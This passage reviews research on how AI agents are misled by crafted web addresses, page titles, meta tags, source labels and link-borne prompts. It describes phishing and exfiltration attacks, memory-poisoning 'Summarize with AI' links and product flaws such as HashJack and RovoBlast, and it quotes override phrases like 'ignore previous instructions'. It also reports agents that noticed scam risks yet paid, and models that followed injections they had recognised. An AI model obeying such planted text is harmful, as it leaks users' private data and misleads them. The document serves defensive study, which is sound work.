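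Models also have good reason to rely on a source more within its field than outside it. In the tests by Khan and colleagues, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons for papers on health and medicine but in 19% for papers on computer vision. They were less consistent about credentials. They reliably favoured journals with higher citation scores, but their response to a news outlet's age could depend on whether the prompt gave the number of years or the founding date.

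Who wrote the label matters most for this subject, but the experiments barely address it. Schuster and colleagues did not specify in their prompts whether the words "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" came from software that had checked the table's origin or from whoever wrote the table. Relying on the label would be sensible if it came from the software, but if it came from the table's writer, that would be like relying on `source=official` in a link. A strong preference for the registry is consistent with either interpretation, so it cannot show whether the models would distinguish between them.

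### Telling models how to treat labels

Several groups tried to use instructions to change how much labels influence models. Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any news source, which made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference. Song and colleagues told agents that a shop's address was unrelated to its prices, and their choices hardly changed. Telling the agents that the less favoured shop was usually cheap reduced the preference by 7 to 23 points. Stating the same price for both products reduced it by 3 to 28 points, which suggests that the agents had partly been using the shop's name to guess prices they had not been given.

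Explicit rules for weighing evidence had larger effects. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts for Qwen3.5-27B, the effect of swapping two sources' records rose from 1 point to about 26. Organising those facts by source made no further difference, but adding a rule on how to weigh them raised the effect to 64 points. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B hardly responded to the records under any of these instructions. In a product where sources supply their own records, a rule like this would also give more weight to false records.

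None of these instructions warned the models that someone might have forged the labels. The nearest test concerns commands instead of factual claims. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) tested an agent whose system prompt said that incoming content was untrusted. Realistic forged "envelopes", the labels that state where a message comes from and how to treat it, were still associated with more security breaches. The paper concludes that labels can make forgery harder but cannot prove where a message came from, and it does not extend its findings to digitally signed labels.

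A warning about forged labels would also affect how models treat honest ones. Pradhan and Goley ran into this problem when they gave models a checklist of the exact statistical flaws to look for. Claude Opus 4.5 relied less on the source when its statistics were impossible (a drop of 0.39), but also when they were valid (a drop of 0.18). Two open models, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1, relied more on the source in both cases.

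## Experiments on web addresses and page metadata: what agents accept and obey

An agent that browses the web has to decide whether to open a link, whether a login page is genuine, and whether to act on a sentence in a page's title. Researchers have tested each decision with addresses, titles and meta descriptions crafted to mislead. The success rates they report range from almost 0% to almost 100%, partly because the studies count very different outcomes as successes.

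### Disguised links

In *Web Fraud Attacks* (2025), Kong and colleagues tested 11 kinds of malicious link. In the basic set-up, the attacker controls an agent that plays a travel assistant. It recommends a link to another agent, an auditor, and the attack succeeds unless the auditor rates the link as high risk. Both agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers tried each link without a defence and then with three defences (A, B and C) borrowed from earlier research on multi-agent systems and prompt injection. Each figure for a single kind of link comes from ten trials:

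| Kind of link | No defence | Defence A | Defence B | Defence C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless domain, no disguise | 80% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Claim of legitimacy in the query parameter | 60% | 20% | 100% | 60% |
| Claim of legitimacy in the subdomain | 50% | 60% | 100% | 90% |
| Claim of legitimacy in the path | 20% | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| Famous site's name in the subdomain | 0% | 60% | 0% | 10% |
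| Famous site's name in the path | 10% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Famous domain with an extra letter | 90% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all 11 kinds | 50.9% | 47.2% | 82.7% | 83.6% |

Averaged over the four columns, the auditor accepted the link with the claim in its query parameter in 60% of trials and the undisguised link in 77.5%. GPT-4o-mini seems to accept most unfamiliar links, and adding the claim did not increase the acceptance rate.

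The claim had different effects on two other agent frameworks, where Kong and colleagues repeated the test with the same model and no defence. Adding the claim lowered acceptance from 100% to 40% on MetaGPT but raised it from 0% to 100% on CAMEL. These figures are rough, since six successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate of about 31% to 83%, but a swing as large as CAMEL's is unlikely to be chance.

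Defence A barely reduced average acceptance, and defences B and C raised it to about 83%. These defences target other attacks, so their failure is weak evidence of how well a defence built for links could work. It does show that adding security instructions can make an agent less safe.

*MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with the same lead author, contains 61,845 addresses of real malicious sites, disguised through the subdomain, path or query parameter. Twelve models rated the risk of these links in ten everyday situations, such as parcel tracking and job search. The models, most of them old by 2026, included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3.1. The attacks' average success rate ranged from 32.9% against GPT-3.5 Turbo to 99.9% against Mixtral 8x7B.

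The lower end of that range reflects how the researchers selected the attacks. If a set of disguises succeeded no more than 10% of the time against one model in one situation, they had another language model analyse the failures and rewrite the disguises. With the original disguises, the average success rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo was only about 14%. The published figure for that model is therefore a fair estimate of what a persistent attacker could achieve, but it overstates the success rate of a typical disguised link.

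Each link also arrived in a message that recommended it. The message about concert tickets, for example, called the link the official ticketing website and said that it handled bookings securely. A model that accepted the link may therefore have been responding to the message. However, in a small comparison on Llama 3 8B, with 20 trials for each link, two links without structural disguises succeeded 15% and 20% of the time, while two with them succeeded 60% and 75% of the time. This suggests that disguises can matter a good deal, at least for that model.

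*MalURLBench* compares success rates by the content of the disguise, but does not give separate rates for subdomains, paths and query parameters. Descriptions and claims, such as that a site is a popular delivery service, succeeded 71.5% of the time on average, compared with 60.9% for imitations of well-known addresses. A general claim has no genuine version for a model to compare it with, but Kong and colleagues suggest that models have seen the real addresses of famous sites in training and sometimes notice that an imitation has the wrong structure.

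The success rate also varied with the situation. It was highest for links to weather reports, at 82.9%, and lower for food delivery and parcels, which involve payments or personal details.

### The missing half: harmless links

Neither study reports how often the models rejected harmless links. Without that figure, a model that rejects every link looks perfect, even though it hasn't distinguished honest addresses from crafted ones.

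The same gap affects the test of URLGuard, the filter that *MalURLBench* proposes as a defence. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, one of the most easily fooled models in their test, on 140 malicious and 140 normal addresses. The malicious ones were variants of the disguises for online shopping. In the nine other situations, average acceptance of malicious addresses fell from about 98% to 17%. It fell to zero in four of them, but only to 61% for music and 70% for weather. The training clearly carried over to new topics, but the researchers scored the filter only on malicious addresses, so a filter that blocked every address would have scored better.

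In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) gave 11 models 1,000 phishing emails containing real malicious addresses and 1,000 legitimate emails, all with text written by a language model, and had them decide whether to follow the links. In a side test during development on Google's Gemini models, he removed the emails and showed only the addresses. The models wrongly flagged 33% of the legitimate addresses, often citing signs of phishing that were not there. An address alone evidently gives a model too little information to judge whether a link is safe, even when nobody has tampered with the address.

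Litvak also found that changing the system prompt could greatly change a model's results. GPT-4o-mini let through 97% of the phishing emails when the prompt described it as an efficient assistant that should avoid delays, and under 1% when the prompt put security first. But the security prompt also made it block roughly 83% of the legitimate emails. More capable models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Across six general prompts, GPT-5.2 caught 94.7% of phishing emails but also blocked 51.7% of legitimate ones.

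### Checking one domain against another

A more specific instruction worked much better at first. Litvak told the models to check whether the domain in the sender's address matched the domain in the link. This check uses the registrable domain instead of the claims around it. With this instruction, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of phishing emails and blocked only 3.8% of legitimate ones.

The results changed completely for emails that broke the expected pattern:

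| Kind of email | Share that GPT-4o-mini blocked |
|---|---|
| All phishing emails | 93.7% |
| Phishing emails with the attacker's own domain in both places | 30.1% |
| All legitimate emails | 3.8% |
| Legitimate emails that link to another organisation's site | 72% |

GPT-4o-mini blocked a larger share of the unusual legitimate emails than of the phishing emails with matching domains. It applied the domain-matching rule faithfully, but the rule was a poor guide in these cases. An attacker can satisfy it by registering one domain, and a colleague can break it by sharing a document through an outside service. Litvak examined detailed explanations from cases where models had let the matching phishing emails through, and 98% of those explanations used reasoning consistent with the rule.

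The low false positive rate also depended on the test collection, in which 98.4% of legitimate emails had matching domains, but links to other organisations' sites are common in ordinary office email. The two unusual groups are fairly small (73 phishing emails and 100 legitimate ones), but the differences are too large to be due to chance.

Narrow instructions could even harm models that were already good at the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 94.6% of phishing emails under the general prompts but 75.4% under a version of the domain rule, although the rule did not tell it to ignore other evidence. Litvak concludes that to close the gap, models probably need outside information, such as a domain's age or whether security companies have reported it.

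### Changing only the form of the address

The studies of disguised links varied several things at once. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) isolated the address more cleanly, though their aim was to learn when an agent will fetch a page to help with a harmful request. They gave four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters a request and a link, and recorded whether the model called its page-fetching tool. The link took 14 forms, including ones that resembled a government site, a university, Microsoft and a link shortener, and all of them led to the same stored page.

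When the user's request was harmful, the form of the address made little difference. The rate at which models fetched the page ranged from 60.9% to 68.5%. Addresses that imitated respectable institutions did not consistently get higher rates: the Microsoft lookalike had the lowest rate, and the government lookalike had one of the higher ones. By comparison, translating the harmful request out of English raised the average rate across ten models from 46.9% to 67.4%.

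Addresses mattered more when the user only asked for a summary. The rates then ranged from 75.2% to 97.2%:

| Form of the address | Harmful request | Request for a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Respectable-looking domain, path hidden | 64.6% | 89.9% |
| The same domain, path describing harmful content | 62.0% | 75.2% |
| Resembling a Microsoft address | 60.9% | 81.6% |
| Resembling a government address | 67.0% | 94.2% |
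| Link shortener | 67.6% | 96.0% |

The models evidently read the path, because describing harmful content there reduced fetching by about 15 points. They fetched the shortened link more often than the government lookalike, so they were not wary of addresses that hid their destination. A harmful request had presumably already given them their main reason to hesitate.

These results do not contradict the high acceptance rates for disguised links. Nawal and colleagues did not test claims of legitimacy or vary the query parameter. Fetching a page is also a smaller commitment than declaring it safe, since a careful agent might reasonably open an unknown page to inspect it.

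### Phishing pages that vouch for themselves

The title and meta tags of a page can also mislead an agent once it has opened the page. Koide and colleagues tested this on models that act as phishing detectors. They built imitation login pages for ten well-known brands and placed them at meaningless random domains. They then inserted 25 messages in eight places, including the title, the meta description, comments in the code and images, which produced 2,000 pages. The models received each page's code, address and a screenshot.

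A sign-in page for a famous brand at a random domain should be an easy case. Without the inserted messages, every model recognised every page as phishing in five repeated trials. With them, the attacks often succeeded:

| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Full defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% |
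| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% |

The minimal prompt asked only whether the site was phishing. The detailed prompt explained how to inspect the domain, appearance and code. It helped GPT-5 a lot but made Grok 4 Fast worse.

An attack counted as successful whenever the model failed to return a valid verdict of phishing, including when it refused or answered in the wrong format. In one case, GPT-5 put a nonsense word where the program expected true or false, though its written explanation correctly listed the signs of phishing. Of the 25 messages, 12 were designed to cause this kind of breakdown rather than change the model's verdict. A breakdown helps the attacker only if the software lets a page through without a valid verdict.

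However, the most effective messages simply made false claims that the page was university research, security training or a company's demonstration. With the minimal prompt, these claims succeeded 58.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 97.3% against Grok 4 Fast. GPT-5 sometimes explained that a site was not a phishing site because it described itself as harmless academic research.

The models gave these free claims far too much weight against the evidence of a copied login page at an unrelated domain.

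Messages in metadata, code comments and hidden page elements generally succeeded more often than messages in visible text or images. Models with better vision were more likely to read messages in images, which made them easier to attack that way.

### Claims in the phishing page's address

Koide and colleagues also tested addresses separately, leaving the pages unchanged and putting five short messages in the subdomain, path, query or fragment, which gave 200 samples. Three messages were claims about research, education or development, and two were commands.

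| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Full defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 33.5% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The same models had recognised all the pages in a baseline test where the addresses contained no message, so the address alone caused the failures in three of the four models. It was much less effective than text inside the page, and a more careful prompt nearly eliminated the effect for GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast. Gemma 3 was unaffected by addresses, although page text misled it fairly easily.

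### A defence that takes the address apart

The full defence, InjectDefuser, has three components. One is a longer prompt that marks page content as untrusted and tells the model to ignore any instructions in it and any claims that the page is for research or training. The markers around the content include a random identifier so that an attacker cannot easily imitate them.

This prompt also lists the scheme, subdomain, registrable domain, path and query on separate lines. Ordinary software splits the address, so the model does not have to work out which of several names identifies the site's owner.

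Another component looks for brand names in the page's title and meta tags, then retrieves the brand's legitimate domains from a reference list so the model can compare them with the page's domain. An attacker who names a famous bank in the title makes the page more convincing to people but also helps expose it, because the software can use the name to look up the bank's real domains. This works only if the list is current and reasonably complete. The last component checks the format of the model's answer.

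Koide and colleagues tested the components together, so their results do not show how much splitting up the address contributed. The combination reduced the success rate of the page attacks to 0.3% for GPT-5 (5 of 2,000 pages), but Llama 4 Maverick still failed on most pages. When Grok 4 Fast was tested on addresses alone, the combination did slightly worse than the detailed prompt.

The researchers then inserted messages into copies of 25 real phishing sites, producing 225 pages. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 52.0% of the time with the minimal prompt and 8.9% with the defence. The rate with the defence is much higher than it was on the artificial pages. This may be because real pages are harder, but the test also used a different selection of messages, a third of which were the especially effective claims of legitimacy.

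To measure false positives, they ran the detectors on 250 legitimate but little-known websites. With the full defence, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 1.2% and Grok 4 Fast 4.4%, both slightly less than with the minimal prompt. Llama 4 Maverick's rate rose from 2.0% to 3.6%, and Gemma 3's rose from 6.5% to 25.2%, so part of Gemma 3's improved resistance probably came from calling more sites phishing. The sample was made up of ordinary websites and was not designed to include genuine security training or research pages, which are the most likely to be wrongly flagged when a model ignores a site's claim to be one.

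### Titles and descriptions that give orders

A false claim in a title leads to a wrong verdict, but a title can also contain a command that leads an agent to act. In *Silent Egress*, Lan and colleagues tested whether a page could make an assistant send a secret to an attacker's server. The user asked for a summary of the page, and the software automatically added the page's title, description and text to the input of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model from 2024.

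The researchers hid instructions in the title, the meta description, the body text or the text of a link. They also varied whether the link led directly to the page and how complicated the instructions were. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, and the model sent data to the attacker in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%).

When the link was direct and the instructions were simple, the attack succeeded in all 30 runs that used the page title and in 29 of 30 that used the meta description. More complicated instructions succeeded in 60% to 90% of runs, depending on the combination. In 95% of the successful attacks, the summary the user saw gave no sign of the leak. The model never contacted the attacker's server in 120 runs with harmless pages, so the instructions caused the leaks.

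Lan and colleagues deliberately made the attack easier by putting the secret directly in the model's input, limiting the system prompt to a bare description of the tool format, and passing on the page's text without cleaning it. Real products may do none of this. They argue that more capable models could be even more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably, but they tested no other model. GPT-5's results in the phishing test suggest that a capable model can also be better at ignoring instructions in web content. The 88.1% figure is best read as showing that this kind of attack works, not as an estimate of the risk in current products.

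They compared several defences, using instructions in the page's body text and 30 runs for each condition:

| Defence | Model tried to send the secret | Secret reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Tags marking page content as untrusted data | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags and warning together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| List of permitted domains | 100% | 0% |

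The tags came with an explanation that nothing inside them was an instruction, and the model ignored that explanation every time. This is consistent with the probing experiments, in which tool tags only slightly changed how models represented text that looked like a user's. The warning had some effect, and combining it with the tags improved the result by a further three runs in 30, which could easily be chance.

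The list of permitted domains worked because separate software refused to send requests to any domain not on it, even though the model still obeyed the page in every run. According to the theory, this is the right approach when deception is hard to detect. The test was easy, however, because the attacker's domain was clearly not on the list. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might send data through a compromised site that the list allows. They did not measure how many legitimate requests such a list would block. Theirs contained only four domains, which would make an assistant nearly useless for general browsing.

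Filters that inspected outgoing requests also stopped every leak. When a filter for random-looking text was active, the model stopped even trying to send the secret, which is puzzling because a filter that acts on finished requests should not change what the model attempts. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided such text under monitoring, but they do not show how it could have known about the filter.

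### Why the success rates differ so much

The studies measured different decisions, and some of them did not test harmless cases at all:

| Study | What counts as success for the attacker | Harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| *Web Fraud Attacks* | An auditor does not rate the link as high risk | No error rate given |
| *MalURLBench* | The model accepts the link | No error rate given |
| Litvak | The model follows a link in a phishing email | 1,000 legitimate emails |
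| Koide and colleagues | The model gives anything but a valid verdict of phishing | 250 legitimate sites |
| Lan and colleagues | Data reaches the attacker's server | 120 runs with harmless pages |

The table omits the study by Nawal and colleagues because they measured how often models fetched a page but did not count a fetch as a successful attack through the address.

The choice of model accounts for much of the variation in acceptance rates. Kong and colleagues tested the same kinds of link with the same framework and arrangement of agents, and found average acceptance of 93.6% with GPT-4o-mini, 51.4% with DeepSeek-Reasoner and 27.3% with Qwen-Plus. Size and age do not fully explain such differences. In *MalURLBench*, GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted fewer malicious links than the newer GPT-4o-mini, which accepted about 90%. An older model may be more inclined to call any link risky, and a test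 without harmless links can't distinguish that from better judgement.

Acceptance of malicious links also depends on how the agents work together. With GPT-4o-mini on MetaGPT, average acceptance was 93.6% when a second agent reviewed the travel assistant's recommendation and 59.1% when two agents debated. In the debate, another agent proposed a safe alternative, so the agents could compare the malicious link with a safe one. People find it easier to choose between two links than to judge one alone, and the same may be true of models.

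Researchers also chose their attacks differently. Lan and colleagues used simple, explicit commands, while *MalURLBench* rewrote unsuccessful disguises. Nawal and colleagues varied only the appearance of the address, without trying to persuade the models of anything, so it is unsurprising that their rates changed by less than eight points under harmful requests, while other studies found differences of 50 points or more.

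### Agents from late 2026 on scam sites

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. In the most recent study, *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Kimi K3. They rebuilt 363 reported scam websites, including fraudulent shops and investment schemes, and asked agents to do ordinary tasks on them, such as booking a rental. They also built 53 legitimate sites in the same way. Every scam site displayed a warning sign, such as a deposit that would not count towards the rent, before the agent could pay or hand over information.

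The agents went ahead on 11% of scam tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, 18% with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 35% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the highest rate of the six models. They completed 94% to 100% of tasks on the legitimate sites, so they were not avoiding scams by refusing every task. On sites that impersonated a brand or an authority, the rates were 10% to 23%. Some models went ahead much more often on investment fraud, at rates of up to 58%.

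Addresses had little influence. Hiding the address from three of the models raised deception by only 2 points, and only 3.2% of the responses that identified a suspicious site relied on the address alone. In another comparison, Wu and colleagues removed fabricated reviews, security seals and staff pages. Deception rose by 5 points, a change small enough to be chance, though it should have fallen if these features had been persuading the agents. The agents may have treated them as a reason for suspicion, or mostly ignored them.

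The agents' main weakness was failing to act on risks they noticed. In 45% of the cases where they went ahead, they had already mentioned a specific risk. They often justified continuing by pointing to the user's request, treating an instruction to book a rental, for example, as permission to pay a stranger. When Wu and colleagues asked the models whether each site was a scam, the models recognised 97% of the scams, including 95% of those that had previously deceived them. They raised false alarms on legitimate sites at most 9% of the time. Similarly, models in the source-label experiments could identify the more reliable source but did not always use that knowledge to choose an answer.

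Adding a one-sentence warning to the user's request that some sites might be scams cut the deception rate by 24 points in the three models tested. It also reduced completed tasks on legitimate sites by 3 points, a much smaller loss than Litvak found with his general security prompt. This may be partly because the scam sites showed clear signs of fraud that an alert agent could find, whereas a carefully written phishing email may contain very few.

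*ScamWorld* did not test hidden meta descriptions, because its agents saw a screenshot, the address and a list of the page's elements, but not the page's code. Its sites imitated scams aimed at people and contained no commands for AI systems. Several of the six models it tested are their makers' smaller, faster versions. In these studies, the most recent models tested on crafted titles and meta tags are GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast, both from 2025.

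Wu and colleagues also told two of the models that they could consult other websites, which would have given them independent evidence. Neither model visited another site in any of 100 attempts.

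## Observations of the web and of deployed assistants

In laboratory tests, researchers choose both the crafted text and the model that reads it, so the success rates don't show how common crafted text is on the web or whether it works on the products people use. Some evidence on these questions comes from web crawls, reports of product flaws and tests that developers publish. A crawl can show how common one kind of crafted text is, and a flaw report can show that an attack on a product was possible. Neither gives the rate of harm, which also depends on how often assistants read the text, how often they act on it and how much damage follows.

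### Injected commands in a crawl of the web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl. Running a detection model on that much text would have been too expensive, so they looked for 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions" and its variants. They added 3,346 matches from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for servers.

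Tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases as real injections, so two reviewers sorted the real from the harmless matches, often judging groups of similar cases together. They confirmed 15,387 of the 31,206 matches, on 11,722 pages. The only matches they accepted without this review were in HTTP headers, the lines of technical information that a server sends before a page.

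Common Crawl supplied 9,676 of the pages, or about eight in every million the researchers searched. At that frequency, even if a detector caught every injection, wrongly flagging 1% of harmless pages would produce about 1,250 false alarms for each real one. The pages from Censys and Shodan don't help estimate a rate, because the researchers asked those services only for pages that matched.

Much of the text was copied, with 54 wordings accounting for 95% of the injections. The most common wording, used in 3,504 injections, told the model to return random numbers. One site had the same text on 540 pages, telling AI systems to treat each page as the authoritative source on its subject and to trust no other. The injections in Common Crawl came from only 285 hosts, so the number of people who decided to use them is much smaller than the number of injections.

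Many of the people who wrote these injections were not attacking anyone. The researchers linked 4,093 injections to protecting personal or copyrighted material from AI systems. Another 3,096 were meant to expose bots, for example by telling any AI system that writes job applications to begin with the words "I AM A BOT". The largest group, 8,894 injections, was meant to disrupt the model's work, mostly by asking for nonsense. Only 1,521 promoted a product, a source or a person, and 13 were meant to extract private data. Some injections are counted under more than one purpose. A page that contains such a command may otherwise be honest, so an assistant that discarded every page with an injection would lose some good sources.

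The sites' own operators had written about 80% of the injections, so checking who owns the domain would not expose those. Injections also tend to last. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 66% already contained one.

### Text that visitors don't see

The injections were in these places:

| Place | Injections |
|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 |
| Ordinary page elements, such as paragraphs | 4,608 |
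| Structured data, mostly written for search engines | 1,996 |
| Comments in the code | 675 |
| Meta tags | 213 |
| Page title | 8 |

About 70% of the injections were outside the ordinary page elements, where browsers do not display them. Most of those inside the ordinary elements were also hidden, for instance in text the same colour as the background. When the researchers loaded the pages in January 2026, they found only 236 injections that a visitor could see. They could not check another 1,669 because the page or the injection was no longer there.

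An injection in an HTTP header can affect a model only if the assistant's software passes the header to it. Some tools give the model only a page's address, title and text, so many of these injections probably reach web crawlers but not the models behind consumer assistants.

Only 1.4% of the injections were in titles and meta tags. Many of those in meta tags were in preview tags. Crafted text in these fields was effective in the experiments by Koide and colleagues and by Lan and colleagues, but few website owners seem to have put such text there by late 2025, at least in the form of commands with familiar wording.

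### How often models obeyed

The researchers then took 100 different injections from the collection, each with the page it came from. They asked 13 models to summarise each page in four formats, which gave 5,200 trials, and checked by hand whether the model had followed the injection instead:

| Format of the page | Model followed the injection | Model failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
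| Snapshot of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models reading plain text were the most vulnerable, following 8.0% of injections. The two closed models, one of which was GPT-5.4, followed 0.6% across all formats.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* attributes the higher rate for plain text to the loss of structure. HTML code shows that a sentence is in a comment or an invisible element, but after software has reduced the page to plain text, the same sentence looks like part of the article. This explanation is plausible, although the formats also differed in other ways. HTML and raw responses were often too long for the model's context window, so some trials that seemed to show resistance had in fact failed. But excluding the failed trials raises the rate for HTML to only about 1.4%,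 so they do not explain most of the gap.

Some formats may also have removed the injection itself. A snapshot can omit hidden text, and plain text normally leaves out headers and comments. In those trials, the model would have had no injected instruction to follow.

In six trials, the model explicitly identified the malicious injected instruction and still followed it, for example by switching to German. Dong and colleagues had found the same gap between recognition and behaviour in their probing experiments.

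Combining the two halves of the study gives a rough rate. An assistant that summarised a million random pages from the crawl as plain text would read about eight that contained an injection. If it obeyed 3.9% of them, it would follow about one injection for every three million pages. This rate doesn't measure harm, because people don't ask assistants to read random pages, and an attacker can send a page directly to a chosen victim. But obeying most of these injections would only produce a useless summary.

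### What a phrase search misses

The researchers report that 99% of the injections told the model to abandon its task. However, they searched for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so they were unlikely to find other kinds of injection. False claims such as `source=official` contain none of these phrases.

Adding words such as "official" to the search would not solve the problem, because they appear on a vast number of honest pages and reviewers would have to check whether each claim was true. The researchers would have excluded such claims anyway, because they confirmed a match only if the text worked as an instruction to a model. Their count therefore does not measure how common false claims are, even though Koide and colleagues found such claims were the most effective messages in their phishing tests.

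A crawl also misses most links that people send to one another. If someone adds misleading text to a genuine address and emails it to a victim, the altered link does not appear in a public archive of web pages.

### "Summarize with AI" buttons

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that they had found 50 different prompts in emailed links to AI assistants over 60 days. The prompts tried to make the assistants remember a company as a trusted source or recommend its products. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. The researchers named the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning".

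All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. They typically hid the prompt behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Anyone can add such a button to a website with a free software package, and the makers of these tools advertise them as a way to build "presence in AI memory".

The technique works in four steps:

1. The button links to an assistant's genuine website, with a prompt in a query parameter. The prompt asks for a summary of the company's article and also asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.
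2. When a reader clicks the button, the prompt becomes the reader's own message. Depending on the product, the software sends it immediately or waits for the reader to do so.
3. The model writes the summary. If the product has a memory that lasts between conversations, the model may also save the statement about the company.
4. In later conversations, the software adds the saved statement to the model's input along with the user's real preferences.

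A model that respected role tags perfectly would still obey the command, as with any prefilled prompt. Training the model to ignore commands in web pages would not help either, because the command no longer appears to come from one.

The request is also unremarkable, since many people might want an assistant to remember which newspaper they rely on. The model receives identical input whether a user types the request or a company puts the same words in a link. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe this kind of case.

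The assistant's software has the missing information, because it took the text from a link. It could show the user the whole prompt and wait for approval, or save nothing to memory based on a link alone. Ordinary websites have long needed similar protection against forged requests.

Once the statement is in memory, its origin is much harder to discover. The model may have only a note that the user considers the company trustworthy, with no sign that the company wrote it. In the experiments on source labels, a brand's name alone changed what agents chose, so a stored endorsement could plausibly affect recommendations too. Microsoft adds that many of these sites have comment sections or forums, and that an assistant that treats the site as trustworthy might treat strangers' posts there the same way.

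Microsoft counted attempts, and its report does not give the number of people who clicked, the number of assistants that saved the instruction, or any measured change in recommendations. According to the report, the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases earlier behaviour could no longer be reproduced. But the practice probably extends beyond 31 companies, because the researchers examined email and the buttons are usually on websites.

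Microsoft advises companies to find such links by searching for AI assistant URLs whose prompts contain words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite". The search suits this technique because the prompt has to ask the assistant to remember something. It would also flag a harmless prompt shared by a colleague if that prompt asked for cited sources. A search for the phrases used in the crawl study would probably have missed the prompts in these links, since none of Microsoft's published examples tells the assistant to ignore earlier instructions.

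### Flaws in products that read text from links

Text from a link can do more damage if the assistant has access to private data and can send requests to other websites. Security researchers have found several products with this problem:

| Flaw | Product | Location of the attacker's text | Date of report | Date of fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HashJack | Comet (Perplexity) | Fragment | 30 July 2025 | 18 November 2025 |
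| HashJack | Copilot in Edge (Microsoft) | Fragment | 20 August 2025 | 27 October 2025 |
| HashJack | Gemini in Chrome (Google) | Fragment | 23 August 2025 | None by 25 November 2025 |
| CometJacking | Comet (Perplexity) | Query parameters | 27–28 August 2025 | Uncertain |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal (Microsoft) | Query parameter | August 2025 | By 13 January 2026 |
| RovoBlast | Rovo (Atlassian) | Query parameter | 4 November 2025 | 8 July 2026 |

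Reprompt and RovoBlast had the same basic cause as the poisoned recommendations. According to *Reprompt* (2026) by Varonis, the security company that found the flaw, Copilot Personal ran a prompt from a link as if the user had typed it and pressed enter. Copilot's safeguard against leaking personal data in web requests covered only the first request, so later ones could send the data to an attacker. Windows Central (2026) gives the dates of the report and the patch.

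Rovo is a workplace assistant that can search a company's documents, messages and other connected services. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) explains that Rovo treated text from a link as trusted input and gave no warning that someone else had written it. One click on the link let an attacker use the victim's access to find internal documents and send their contents outside the company.

Atlassian fixed the flaw on its own servers, so crafted links no longer insert and run an attacker's instructions. The public disclosure record, loacker's *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, states that the person who reported the flaw confirmed the fix, which came eight months after the report. The Hacker News (2026) distinguishes RovoBlast from another attack on Rovo that uses commands hidden in a document. Changing how Rovo handles links does not stop that attack,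 and customers can only reduce the risk by limiting which applications and groups may use Rovo.

CometJacking is an attack on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. The security company LayerX found that Comet treated parts of a link's query string as instructions, which could expose a user's emails and calendar. PPC Land reports that Perplexity at first saw "no security impact". Valasys Media reports a later patch, but this secondary account is weaker evidence than a notice from Perplexity or LayerX would be.

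*HashJack* (Simonovich, 2025), a report from the security company Cato Networks, describes links to genuine websites with instructions in the fragment, the part of the address after the "#". The page opens normally, but if the user asks the browser's assistant about it, the browser gives the model the full address, including the fragment. The model receives the attacker's words as information about the page instead of as the user's message, so a model that separated the two perfectly could have resisted the attack.

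In tests, Simonovich's prompts led all three affected assistants to add false information or a link to a fake login page to their answers. Only Comet also sent a user's data to an attacker without the user doing anything further. Edge asked for confirmation before it opened a link from the assistant, and Chrome often turned such links into Google searches. The same prompts did not work on Anthropic's Claude for Chrome or OpenAI's Atlas browser, though prompts written specifically for those products might have done better.

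The companies disagreed about how serious HashJack was. Perplexity's bug-reporting service first closed the case as not applicable, but Perplexity later rated it critical. Google classified the behaviour as intended and rated its severity low. A lower rating for Gemini is understandable because it could not send data on its own, but a false security notice in an assistant's answer could still convince a user who is looking at their real bank's website.

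Fixing one product has not stopped similar flaws from appearing in others. In June 2026, Varonis updated its report on Reprompt to say it had found a comparable chain of attacks, SearchLeak, in Copilot's search service for businesses. United Nations University describes CoSnitch, another flaw in Copilot Personal that needed only one click.

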